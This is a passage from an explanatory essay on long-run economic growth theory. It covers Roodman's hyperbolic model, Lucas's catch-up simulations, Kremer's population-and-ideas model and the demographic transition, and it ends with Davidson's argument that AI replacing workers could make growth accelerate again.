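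Richer societies spend more on research, so a growth model is more realistic if output affects technology too. Roodman illustrates the result with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input, taking them from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows 4-fold in the first generation and 9-fold in the second, and by the same arithmetic it would grow 49-fold in the third.

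In the hyperbolic law, growth is constant only if *B* is exactly zero. It speeds up if *B* is even slightly above zero and slows down if *B* is slightly below. Davidson found a similar problem in most theories that try to explain technology as well as capital. Each produces constant growth only when some number in it takes one precise value, and there is usually no good reason why it should. Davidson had expected constant growth to be easier to explain, and came to think it more likely that the steady period is temporary.

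Roodman finds that growth can accelerate even though new ideas are getting harder to find, because a larger economy can spend so much more on research that technology still advances faster. Using American data for 1930–2015 from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Roodman estimates that each doubling of technology cuts the progress from a given amount of research spending to about an eighth of its previous level. In Roodman's illustrative model, growth would still accelerate unless each doubling cut that progress to about a five-hundredth.

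One weakness of the argument is that it assumes more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. It also shows only that acceleration is easy to explain. American income has grown steadily for a century and a half, and a theory that cannot easily explain this is probably missing something. Roodman concludes only that, without a natural theory of steady growth, it is hard to rule out a return to acceleration or a move to slower growth.

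### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, in 2047 or ever. Solow joked about the difference between predicting that a quantity will eventually pass any limit and predicting that it will do so "before Christmas". An equation that gives infinity usually omits something that becomes important before that point. Roodman cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who see such results as warnings that a system is about to change its behaviour.

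The equation assumes that every improvement spreads around the world instantly, whereas inventions take years to come into use. Allowing for these delays would keep output finite, but it could still become enormous. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of growth on that scale.

The equation also leaves out natural resources. Roodman added them to a simulated economy, where they renewed slowly while production used them up. Growth accelerated as before, but the boom exhausted the resources and output then fell to almost nothing. The simulation probably exaggerates the collapse, because people in it keep investing in the same way throughout. But it shows that growth can accelerate for thousands of years without output ever becoming infinite, so the impossibility of infinite output is not a good reason to reject every theory of acceleration.

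Small differences can also decide the outcome. In another pair of simulations, Roodman changed the starting amounts of technology, capital and skills by about a third of a percent, and one economy took off around 1800 while the other declined. When the random model starts from the tiny output of 1 million BCE, about 98 percent of simulated histories never take off.

Roodman concludes from this that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that growth could rise sharply or collapse. On this reading, the model gives reason to consider a wider range of futures, in both directions, than a forecast in which growth always returns to a fixed average, but little reason to single out 2047.

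## How catch-up and population growth raised the world's growth rate

World output can grow faster and faster even if the leading economy's growth rate never changes. World growth is the average of countries' growth rates, weighted by each country's share of world output. Suppose rich countries produce half of world output and grow at 2 percent a year, newly industrialising countries produce 40 percent and grow at 5 percent, and stagnant countries, with no growth, produce the rest. World growth is then 3 percent. If rich countries instead produced a quarter of world output and stagnant countries the rest, world growth would be 0.5 percent.

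Economists call this a composition effect. It explains the last two centuries differently than Roodman does. World growth rose because one country after another left stagnation, and because latecomers grew faster than the leader while catching up. Once most countries have caught up, world growth should fall back to the leader's rate.

### Lucas's staggered start

Lucas turned this argument into a simulation in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, a simplified version of an earlier model by the economist Robert Tamura. In 1800 every country has an income of $600 per person. One country starts to grow at 2 percent a year and never stops. The others stay at $600 until chance sets them going. Once a country has started, it grows faster the further it is behind:

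follower's growth rate = 0.02 + 0.025 × ln(leader's income / follower's income)

If a country starts growing in 1900, the leader has already grown at 2 percent a year for a century, so the leader's income is about $4,350, or 7.2 times the follower's. The natural logarithm of 7.2 is 1.98, and multiplying it by 0.025 gives almost 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Adding the leader's 2 percent gives the follower a growth rate of about 7 percent in its first year.

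The follower's extra growth shrinks as it gains on the leader. The logarithm of the income gap shrinks by 2.5 percent a year, so it halves about every 28 years. The country that started in 1900 grows at 4.5 percent in 1928, 3.2 percent in 1956 and 2.4 percent in 2000, when its income is 85 percent of the leader's.

The formula makes later starters grow faster, because the leader has had more time to pull ahead:

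| Year of starting | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's | Growth in the first year | Growth 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 2.7 | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 1900 | 7.2 | 7.0% | 3.4% |
| 1950 | 19.5 | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| 2000 | 52.5 | 11.9% | 4.8% |

The chance that a stagnant country starts growing in any given year rises from 0.001 at the beginning towards 0.03. The average wait would be a thousand years at the first rate and about 33 at the second.

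Average world income hardly grows at first, because almost every country is stagnant. Its growth rate then climbs past the leader's 2 percent, peaks near 3.3 percent around 1970 and falls back towards 2 percent. The rate rises because each new group of countries to start growing grows faster than the last. It falls because fewer countries are left to start and the earlier starters slow down. A forecaster who saw only the rise could easily mistake it for permanent acceleration.

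China's growth is a rough check on the formula. In the simulation, a country that starts in 1980 averages 7.7 percent growth a year over its first forty years. Chinese output grew by 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, or about 8.5 percent per person.

### Lucas's later tests and caveats

Lucas (2007), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, tested a modified version of the model against two sets of historical data. The first covers growth in 112 countries between 1960 and 2000. Rich countries all grew at close to 2 percent a year, but the poorest countries ranged from rapid growth, as in South Korea, to decline, so poverty alone doesn't produce fast growth.

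The picture is much tidier among the 39 countries that the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner classed as open. An open country had to have moderate tariffs and import quotas, no black market in currency, no state monopoly on exports and no socialist government. Most of these countries lie close to a single curve:

growth rate = 0.02 × (leader's income / follower's income)^(2/3)

A country with 30 percent of American income, such as Poland or Mexico at the time, could grow at about 4.5 percent a year on this curve.

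The second data set covers 50 countries and goes back to 1820. It shows how many years each country took to raise its income per person from $2,000 to $4,000, in 1990 prices. Britain and the Netherlands took more than 50 years, but countries that reached $2,000 after 1950 took only 10 to 20. Latecomers have therefore grown faster than early starters did at the same income, as the simulation requires.

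The poorest open countries, Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, all grew far more slowly than the curve predicts. Lucas explains that the formula describes the flow of ideas but leaves out whether people in the receiving country can use them. Taken literally, it makes potential growth infinite as a country's income approaches zero. The 2000 formula has a milder version of the same tendency, which is why it predicts growth of almost 12 percent for a country starting in 2000.

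Lucas therefore added traditional farming, which absorbs new technology slowly. In the revised model, a typical open country starts in 1960 with an income of $830 and 80 percent of its workers on farms. It falls further behind the leader for five years, reaches peak growth of just over 5 percent after 25 years and takes more than a century to reach half of American income. Under the 2000 formula, a country starting in 1960 would reach that level in about 60 years. If the revision is right, catch-up raises world growth by less at its peak but does so for longer.

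These tests support the model as a description of what a country can achieve, but they are weaker evidence about the world average. Lucas excluded closed economies when fitting the curve, and attributed their poor performance to bad policies, wars and similar causes. But the world average includes those economies, and in 1960 they contained most of the world's people. The openness classification also has two flaws, which Lucas concedes. It treats a country as open or closed for the whole period, and in Europe it separates western market economies from eastern communist ones, so it cannot distinguish the effect of trade policy from that of central planning.

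### World growth since 1820

The table below splits world growth into population growth, frontier growth and catch-up to show how much of the actual acceleration came from composition. World output follows Roodman's series to 1973, Maddison's estimates from then to 2000, and growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) after that. Frontier growth is growth in American income per person, and catch-up is what remains after subtracting population growth and frontier growth from world growth.

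| Period | World output | Population | Frontier | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.9 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 1.6 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 1.2 | 1.2 | +1.3 |
| 2025 | 3.4% | 0.9 | 1.5 | +1.0 |

The world's growth rate rose by 4.1 percentage points between 1820–1870 and 1950–1973. Population growth contributed 1.5 points of the rise, the change in catch-up 1.4 and faster growth at the frontier 1.2. Catch-up, which is composition in the strict sense, explains about a third of the acceleration, and population growth slightly more. Together they account for about 70 percent, but the rise in frontier growth is still substantial and needs another explanation.

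The catch-up term was negative until 1950 because stagnant countries held the world's average growth below the leader's rate. Lucas estimates that income per person stayed at about $600 until 1950 in Africa and most of Asia, which held about two-thirds of the world's people in 1990. Only countries that are now rich converged. Among these, Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, found that the five richest in 1870 had the five slowest growth rates from then until 1960. The stagnant majority elsewhere could easily outweigh the gains from this convergence.

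The catch-up term in the early periods depends on which country is treated as the leader. British income per person grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1870 and 1913. Using Britain instead of the United States as the leader changes the catch-up term for that period from −0.5 to +0.3 percentage points, because American growth then counts as catch-up.

The composition argument fits the jump after 1950 best. World growth rose by 3.1 percentage points from 1913–1950 to 1950–1973, and the catch-up term accounts for 1.7 of them. Lucas also attributes the record growth rates after the war mainly to the spread of industrial growth beyond Europe. Japan and continental Europe did much of the early catching up, though part of this was recovery from the war.

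World income per person grew by about 3 percent a year in 1950–1973, close to the simulation's peak of 3.3 percent. Growth then slowed to 1.5 percent in 1973–2000 and recovered to 2.5 percent in 2000–2019. The simulation has no mechanism that would halve world growth and then revive it, because income gaps close smoothly and new countries keep starting to grow. The OECD's *The World Economy*, a summary of Maddison's work, attributes the weak average after 1973 to stagnation or decline outside Asia that offset Asia's advance.

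### Population growth peaked at almost the same time

By DeLong's figures, world population growth rose from 0.2 percent a year in 1500–1800 to 0.6 percent in the nineteenth century, 0.9 percent in 1900–1950 and 1.9 percent in 1950–1975. It peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, a rate that would double the population in 33 years if it lasted. By 2025 it had fallen to about 0.9 percent.

This peak is also partly a composition effect. Lucas divides the world into five groups of countries and plots each group's population growth against its income. In every group, population growth was well below 1 percent in 1750 and rose steeply when industrialisation began. In the four richer groups, it later fell as people chose smaller families. In Asia and Africa, the largest group, it had only levelled off by 1990. Because the groups went through the same stages at different times, world population growth was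 highest when the most populous regions were near their own peaks.

In Lucas's simulation, growth in income per person peaks around 1970, two years after the actual peak in population growth. Half a century earlier or later, the world would not have had both fast catch-up by Europe and Japan and 2 percent population growth. A curve fitted through the 4.9 percent growth rate of total output in 1950–1973 can therefore make two temporary increases look like a single lasting acceleration.

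### China, India and the latest figures

By Maddison's estimates, China and India produced about half of world output in 1820 and less than a tenth in 1950. Their stagnation was a large part of why average world income fell so far behind America's. Since 2000 their growth has narrowed the gap. Over that period catch-up has contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to world growth, more than either population growth or growth at the frontier, and more than twice its contribution in 1950–1973.

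The IMF expected China's economy to grow by 4.2 percent in 2026 (Ferreira, 2025, *IMF Sees Global Growth Slowing to 3.2% in 2025*) and India's by 6.4 percent (Brusnahan, 2026, *IMF: Global stability and growth a 'balancing of divergent forces'*). Adjusted for price differences between countries, China produces about a fifth of world output and India about a twelfth. At these growth rates, the two countries would supply about 1.4 percentage points of the 3.1 percent world growth that the IMF forecast in October for 2026. The rest of the world would grow at about 2.4 percent.

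Just 32 countries account for 95 percent of world economic growth, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

The IMF estimates that the world economy grew 3.4 percent in 2025, the latest full year, according to China Daily's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). World population grew by about 0.9 percent that year, so output per person grew by about 2.5 percent. Ferreira gives a forecast of 2.0 percent for American output growth, or about 1.5 percent per person after subtracting population growth of roughly half a percent. The catch-up term is the difference between the two per-person rates, about 1 point.

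Much of that point depends on how statisticians combine countries. The 3.4 percent uses purchasing power parities, which value the same haircut or meal equally in every country. Because services are cheap in poorer countries, this method raises those countries' weight in the total. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $210 trillion by this method and $118 trillion at market exchange rates. At market exchange rates, world growth was only 2.9 percent, and the catch-up term falls to about half a point. Anyone claiming that fast-growing followers raise world growth by a given amount should therefore state which measure they use.

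Lucas predicted in 2004 that population growth would fall below 1 percent a year and that world output growth would fall back towards 3 percent. Both predictions look right so far, although output growth first rose for a time. The IMF projects world output growth of 2.4 percent at market exchange rates by 2031. Roodman's law, by contrast, implies growth of about 7 percent a year at 2019's level of output. The composition explanation fits recent growth much better, but the slowdown it predicts is far from complete, as catch-up still adds between half a percentage point and a full point a year to world growth.

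### Two growth regimes or several

An exchange on the Progress Forum, a discussion site about economic and technological progress, shows where supporters and critics of the composition argument disagree. The post that began it, *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find*, accepts that each new idea takes more effort than the last, but argues that people's ability to find ideas has grown faster than the difficulty, since growth has accelerated over the long run. If only the difficulty mattered, hunter-gatherers would have progressed fastest, because all the easy discoveries were still ahead of them.

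One commenter replied that income per person at the frontier has grown at a remarkably constant rate for about 200 years. Citing Lucas's simulation, the commenter argued that world growth accelerated only because more countries left stagnation and then caught up quickly, and that it will slow once no stagnant countries remain. The commenter doubted Roodman's essay for the same reasons and added that population growth should approach zero.

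A commenter in the thread said 200 years was too short a period and quoted a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. If income at the frontier was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown at 2 percent a year for the previous thousand years, income in the year 1000 would have been a hundredth of a cent, which nobody could live on. Growth must have been much slower for most of that time.

Romer's calculation shows that growth rose, but it is consistent with either one rise or several. The reply accepted that growth might come in distinct regimes and argued that there were more than two. Progress was extremely slow in the Stone Age, somewhat faster after farming began, faster again after the printing press and early modern science, and faster still after industrialisation. If growth has moved to a faster regime several times, it could do so again.

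The first commenter answered that the data cannot establish so many steps. The leading country changes over time, so a record of the frontier has to join figures from several places. Early estimates are also so sparse that one of them may fall in an unusually good or bad period. An apparent rise between the years 1 and 1000 might only reflect which two years happen to have estimates. This is a strong objection to any claim about ancient incomes. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which describes an updated set of historical estimates, also offers some support for a late change, since it finds pockets of growth before 1820 but no acceleration of the world economy until after that date.

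The thread's best evidence for several regimes avoids income estimates altogether. It comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated the price of light:

| Period | Change in the real price of light |
|---|---|
| 38,000–1750 BCE | fell about 17 percent in total |
| 1750 BCE to the early 1800s | fell 0.06 percent a year |
| 1800–1900 | fell 2.3 percent a year |
| Twentieth century | fell 6.3 percent a year |

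The figures track the best technology of each period, so growth in the number of industrialised countries cannot explain the acceleration. They also show progress speeding up long before 1800. But light is only one product. Its price fell almost three times as fast in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth, while growth in American income per person rose only modestly. One technology can accelerate rapidly without the whole economy doing the same, so the price of light is weak evidence about overall growth at the frontier.

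### What composition cannot explain

The changing composition of the world economy can't explain the acceleration before 1800. Income per person hardly grew anywhere, so no countries were catching up fast enough to raise the average, yet the world's growth rate had already risen about tenfold. Lucas himself interprets the accelerating population growth of those centuries as a sign of technological progress. The composition argument is therefore a reply to Roodman about the last two hundred years, when most of the rise in percentage points took place, but not about the previous twelve thousand.

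It also does not explain why the leader began to grow. Lucas sets the leader's growth in the simulation to rise from zero to 2 percent in 1800, whereas actual growth in the leading economies was slower at first. In 2004 Lucas said that economists had one theory for the world before industrialisation and another for modern rich countries, but no adequate account of the transition between them.

The return to 2 percent growth is also an assumption. Lucas acknowledges this, calling the long-run behaviour of a follower "completely determined a priori" by that of the United States. The simulation shows that world growth can rise and fall while the leader grows steadily, but it is no evidence that the leader will keep doing so.

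If the leader's growth rose to 5 percent a year and stayed there, with the follower formula unchanged, followers would fall further behind until their incomes were about 30 percent of the leader's. At that ratio, the formula implies 5 percent growth for followers too, so the whole world would end up growing at the leader's new rate.

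## One explanation for both records: when more output stopped meaning more people

World growth accelerated for thousands of years before there was a leading economy for other countries to catch up with, and the leading economy has grown steadily since about 1900. Davidson explains both facts with one theory, in which growth comes from new ideas and new ideas come from people. For most of history, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth accelerated. From about 1880, people in the leading countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Ideas still raised output, but extra output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a steady rate.

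If this explanation is right, the two records cover different regimes of one process, and a forecaster first has to decide which regime the future belongs to. The theory combines several models. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives the simplest account of the accelerating regime. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 2001) and a 2000 paper by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil connect that regime to the modern one.

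### Why shared ideas give increasing returns

Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that average income depends on the number of machines per person but on the total stock of ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea at once.

A second factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the same designs. Doubling technology along with the other inputs therefore more than doubles output, as in Roodman's illustration. Economists call this increasing returns.

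Whether increasing returns make growth accelerate depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. Land is not accumulable, but machines are, because people invest part of what they produce. Labour is accumulable only if higher output leads to a larger population, which stopped being true around 1880.

### When output limited population

Kremer's model starts from a production function with three inputs. In Davidson's notation it is

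*Y* = *A* × *p*^*α* × *W*^(1−*α*)

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *p* is population and *W* is land. The exponents measure how much labour and land matter to production. The amount of land never changes, so we can choose units in which it equals one and drop it. Income per person is then *A*/*p*^(1−*α*), which rises with better technology and falls as more people crowd onto the same land.

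Kremer borrows the next assumption from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when income is below it. If population adjusts quickly, income never moves far from subsistence, and better technology supports more people instead of richer ones:

*A* = subsistence income × *p*^(1−*α*)

If land's exponent is 0.2, for example, a 15 percent improvement in technology allows the same land to support twice as many people.

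The last equation describes research:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*φ* × *p*^*λ*

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is one if twice as many people make twice as many discoveries, and less than one if they often duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* describes how existing technology affects the search for more. When it is one, the same effort always raises technology by the same percentage. Below one, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

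growth rate of *A* = *c* × *p*^*λ* / *A*^(1−*φ*)

A larger population raises the top of this fraction, and better technology raises the bottom because new ideas become harder to find. But in this regime technology and population rise together, with *A* proportional to *p*^(1−*α*). Substituting for *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to

*p*^(*λ* − (1−*α*)(1−*φ*))

Growth accelerates if this exponent is positive, which requires

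*λ*/(1−*α*) > 1−*φ*

The left side is large when a small improvement in technology supports many more potential inventors, and the right side is large when ideas quickly get harder to find.

The American research data from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues give a *φ* of −2.1 if *λ* is one. This is a steep decline in returns, and Davidson treats it as a cautious estimate. The condition becomes 1/(1−*α*) > 3.1, so *α* has to be above about two-thirds, and land's exponent below about one-third. The table shows what happens in the model when population doubles:

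| Land's exponent | Improvement in technology that supports the extra people | Research effort for the same percentage gain | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7% | 1.24 times as much | 1.61 times as high |
| 0.20 | 15% | 1.54 times as much | 1.30 times as high |
| 0.33 | 26% | 2.05 times as much | 0.98 times as high |

In the middle row, the number of potential inventors doubles while the work needed for each percentage gain rises by about half, so technology grows 30 percent faster. In the bottom row, the work slightly more than doubles, and growth slows a little.

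Kremer calls a land share of one-third a "generous" estimate. Landlords usually took less than half the crop from their tenants, and even very poor economies had work outside farming. The true share was therefore probably lower, and the model probably does accelerate, but only by a small margin if the share was close to one-third. Adding machines and buildings to the model reduces land's share, and Kremer uses 0.1 as an example.

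Income per person stays constant in this regime, so output grows in proportion to population, and the exponent on *p* equals the *B* in the hyperbolic law. With Bloom's *φ*, a land exponent of about 0.15 would reproduce Roodman's estimate of *B*, 0.55.

Growth could also have accelerated without population growth if each invention made the next one easier. Kremer calculates that *φ* would have to be about four for this to match the historical pattern. The doubling of technology since the Second World War would then have made it grow eight times as fast, which did not happen. This objection would not apply if *φ* had been about four until recently and then fallen below one, but Kremer finds that implausible because modern inventors rely more on earlier science than tinkerers did.

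### Evidence from five isolated regions

If more people have more ideas, why were China and India not the richest countries of the twentieth century? Kremer answers that technology spreads between countries. Belgium has few people, but it has the education and institutions to use inventions from everywhere. A fair test of whether more people produce more ideas therefore needs populations that could not learn from each other.

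The end of the last ice age supplied one. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Contact almost ceased between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer compared the five regions around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact across the Atlantic:

| Region | Land area (km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's simple model |
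|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | – |

The order of technological development matches the order of size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If every order were equally likely, the chance of this one would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

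Those odds overstate the evidence. Kremer had no census for 10,000 BCE and assumed that each region's initial population was proportional to its land area, so he was in effect ranking the regions by area. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have had more species suitable for farming than Australia, which may be enough to explain why Australians did not take up farming. Larger regions would then tend to come first even if population had no effect on invention.

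The model's numerical fit is also mixed. Kremer set the model to reproduce the Old World's density. It then gives about the right densities for Australia and Tasmania, but less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas. Assuming a larger world population in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises its figure for the Americas to about 0.2, which is still too low.

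Tasmania is the most persuasive case. Archaeologists have found that its people once made bone tools and later lost the skill, and a shortage of animals to domesticate can hardly explain the loss. A small population can lose knowledge when the few people who have it die. This supports a link between population and technology, though we can learn little from it about whether doubling a large population doubles its rate of invention.

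Mokyr (2003) argues that inventions contributed little to growth before the Industrial Revolution, and that better institutions and more trade mattered more. In Kremer's equation, *A* includes anything that raises output from the same land and workers, so better markets would raise it. A larger population can also support more trade and specialisation. But if markets were the main cause of growth, the number of potential inventors is the wrong thing to count, and we can learn little about ancient growth from estimates of *φ* based on modern research.

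### Why population stopped following output

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts to better technology immediately. In a fuller version, population grows only at a limited speed, which depends on income. When income is below subsistence, deaths exceed births. As income rises above that level, population growth rises to a peak and then falls. Kremer gives several reasons for the fall, including more education and higher wages, which increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising children.

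This version explains why incomes eventually took off. A growing population improves technology faster and faster, so population has to grow ever faster to keep income down. But population grows faster only if people are slightly richer, so income creeps upwards. Eventually technology improves so quickly that population cannot keep pace even at its peak growth rate. Income then rises rapidly, parents choose smaller families and population growth falls, which ends the acceleration without any outside shock.

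The demographic transition is the fall in births as incomes rise. Davidson dates it to about 1880, citing records from Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States. Population kept growing after that, but additional output no longer made it grow faster.

In Kremer's population data, over the whole period from one million BCE to 1990, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. That relationship no longer holds. At today's population of about 8.2 billion, it would give growth of 4.3 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 0.9 percent.

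The theory also fits the different dates at which growth stopped accelerating in the two records. Births fell first in the leading countries, where growth in income per person shows little sign of accelerating after about 1900. For the world as a whole, the growth rates of population and output kept rising until around 1970. This timing supports the theory only modestly, because catch-up growth in Europe and Japan was also strongest in the decades before 1970.

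### When population grows independently of output

Suppose population now grows at a rate *n* that does not depend on output. The research equation stays the same:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *p*^*λ* / *A*^(1−*φ*)

The top of the fraction now grows at *λn* a year, and the bottom at (1−*φ*) times the growth rate of technology. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the two are equal, so

growth rate of *A* = *λn*/(1−*φ*)

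As long as *φ* is below one, growth moves towards this rate by itself. When technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, so growth slows. When it grows more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory.

Kremer looked for one pair of values for *λ* and *φ* that would fit both regimes. In the modern regime, population growth of 1 percent a year had to produce technology growth of 2 percent. In the early regime, growth had to be proportional to population. With land's exponent at one-third, *λ* = 1.2 and *φ* = 0.4 meet both conditions. Technology growth in the modern regime is then 1.2 × 1/0.6, or 2 percent a year. Because more people share the same land, income per person grows slightly more slowly, at about 1.7 percent, which is close to the American record. In the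 early regime, the exponent on population is 1.2 − (1/3 × 0.6), or exactly one.

So one set of equations can produce both acceleration and steady growth. But Kremer chose the values of two unknown numbers to match two facts, so the fit shows only that the theory is consistent with both records.

Bloom's estimate implies a much lower steady rate. With *λ* at one and *φ* at −2.1, population growth of 1 percent a year produces technology growth of only 0.3 percent a year. The number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, and Jones attributes only about a fifth of American growth since 1950 to population growth. It is therefore unclear how long the present rate can last.

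The speed of the change between regimes is a further difficulty. Jones derives a formula for how long technology growth takes to cover half the distance to its steady rate:

years = ln((*g*₀ + *g*\*)/*g*₀) / ((1−*φ*) × *g*\*)

Here *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start and *g*\* the steady rate. Suppose technology was growing at 1 percent a year in 1880 and the steady rate was 2 percent. Growth would take about 90 years to reach 1.5 percent with Kremer's *φ* of 0.4, but only about 18 with Bloom's −2.1. Bloom's value fits the frontier record much better, because that record looks steady from about 1900. But at Bloom's value, a steady rate of 2 percent requires research effort to grow by more than 6 percent a year, several times faster than population. The fall in births therefore explains only part of the break, and Davidson's explanation works best when combined with a rising share of people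 in research.

### Other explanations for the break

Growth might have stopped accelerating because good ideas became scarce, regardless of what happened to births. Some evidence supports this. Of the values Jones tried in the 2001 model, a *φ* of 0.5 best fit the past 10,000 years, while Bloom's data for the twentieth century give a *φ* of about −2. The returns to research may therefore have fallen sharply at about the time growth levelled off.

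Davidson replies by changing one thing at a time in the models. Growth would accelerate even with Bloom's steeply diminishing returns if population still depended on output, whereas it would be steady for any *φ* below one if population grew independently of output. Lowering *φ* from 0.5 to −2 doesn't change whether growth is steady or accelerating, so Davidson concludes that the demographic transition was the decisive change.

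A simplified version of Roodman's model shows how much this reply depends on the numbers. Its research equation uses output instead of people, so its *φ* has a different scale. Growth accelerates if the exponents of all accumulable inputs, including capital but not technology, add up to more than −*φ*/(1−*φ*). Bloom's data put *φ* at −3 in this version, so the threshold is 0.75. The exponents of capital and labour add up to about 0.9, so growth accelerates when both are accumulable. If population is independent of output, only capital is accumulable, and its exponent is about 0.4, so growth is steady.

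But Roodman's estimate of *φ*, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.2. At that value, growth would accelerate even if only capital and technology could accumulate, so the demographic transition could not have stopped the acceleration. With data from 1000 CE onward, the estimate falls to −1.3, which is low enough for the transition to have stopped it. Davidson suspects that the higher estimate includes one-off improvements in institutions, and argues that 120 years without acceleration is strong evidence against so high a value for the modern economy.

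That argument doesn't rule out that returns were better in the past and then got worse, as the objection proposes. Worsening returns and the change in labour may well both have contributed. For forecasting, though, only part of the dispute matters, because growth in these models would still accelerate if extra output could again be turned into extra labour, even with research as difficult as it is now. Growth might also speed up without any change in labour if returns improved again.

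Galor and Weil's model gives another reason for steady growth. In it, births fall when technology improves quickly, because parents respond by having fewer children and educating them more, whereas in the 2001 model births fall once people are rich enough. A larger population speeds up growth, faster growth reduces births, and fewer births slow growth again. If growth becomes too slow, births recover. This feedback keeps growth steady without requiring any number in the model to take one precise value. Many other theories of steady growth have that requirement, which is a weakness.

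Davidson accepts that the mechanism is possible but doubts that it explains the modern record. It implies that births should recover when growth slows, but the United Nations projects that fertility will keep falling this century. Even if Galor and Weil are right, the mechanism limits growth through parents' decisions about children, so it would not restrain a workforce that could grow without more births.

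### Why renewed acceleration depends on AI

Davidson concludes that forecasters should not extend the acceleration of world output by default. Roodman's law fits a period in which output limited population, a condition that no longer holds in the leading economies. The slow growth since 1970 is what one would expect after that condition failed, so it is little evidence for or against the law as a description of earlier centuries.

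The acceleration could return if something made labour accumulable again. Davidson imagines a company that develops robots able to do any job more cheaply than a person. Total labour is then the number of people plus the number of robots, and the economy can produce more robots in the same way as other machines:

yearly change in robots = share of output invested in robots × *Y* − robots that wear out

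More output again leads to more workers, some of whom do research. In the simplified Roodman model, the exponent of accumulable inputs rises from 0.4 back to 0.9, above the threshold of 0.75, so growth would accelerate even though new ideas are as hard to find as Bloom's data suggest.

| Period | What extra output leads to | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, who have more ideas | Accelerating |
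| Since about 1880 | Richer people with smaller families | Roughly steady |
| If AI can replace workers | More AI workers, which produce more ideas | Accelerating |

The robots could be AI in any form, even without a body, as long as it can replace workers across a very wide range of tasks, including research. Models of automation differ on how complete the replacement must be. Davidson mentions other technologies that could have the same effect, such as running copies of human minds on computers, artificial wombs and genetic engineering. A change in behaviour could also have this effect, if everyone tried to have as many children as possible.

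AI workers might also restart the process faster than it ran before. In Kremer's account, the old feedback broke down partly because there is a limit to how fast human populations can grow. Factories and data centres have limits too, but AI workers would not need many years of upbringing as children do.

This makes the forecast conditional, so it cannot give a date for the AI itself. Roodman's model has a median of 2043 for 30 percent growth, but it reaches that date by assuming that the feedback already operates. If the feedback depends on AI, the model assumes that the AI has already arrived. Its date therefore can't show that powerful AI will probably arrive by about 2043, even if only AI could plausibly cause such growth.

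Davidson therefore estimated the date of AI separately, using the idea of a virtual worker, an AI that can do any task a highly skilled person could do remotely. A weighted average of three sources gave about a 45 percent chance of one by 2080:

| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed, adjusted by Davidson | 50% | 0.70 |
| A survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
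| Davidson's earlier estimate from comparable technologies | 15% | 0.15 |

Davidson then gave an 80 percent chance that such AI would tend strongly to cause explosive growth, and a 25 percent chance that an unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Together these give about a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives in time. Davidson's overall estimate was roughly 30 percent by 2100, though Davidson said it might have been 15 or 60 percent on another day. Explosive growth without such AI got only a 2 percent chance.

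The growth records affect the second step, through the choice of growth model, but hardly affect the first. Davidson made these estimates in 2021, so the probabilities for AI are out of date. A forecaster who accepts the theory should use current ones, even though the long-run record of world output has barely changed since then.

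## Whether growth in the leading economies sped up before 1870

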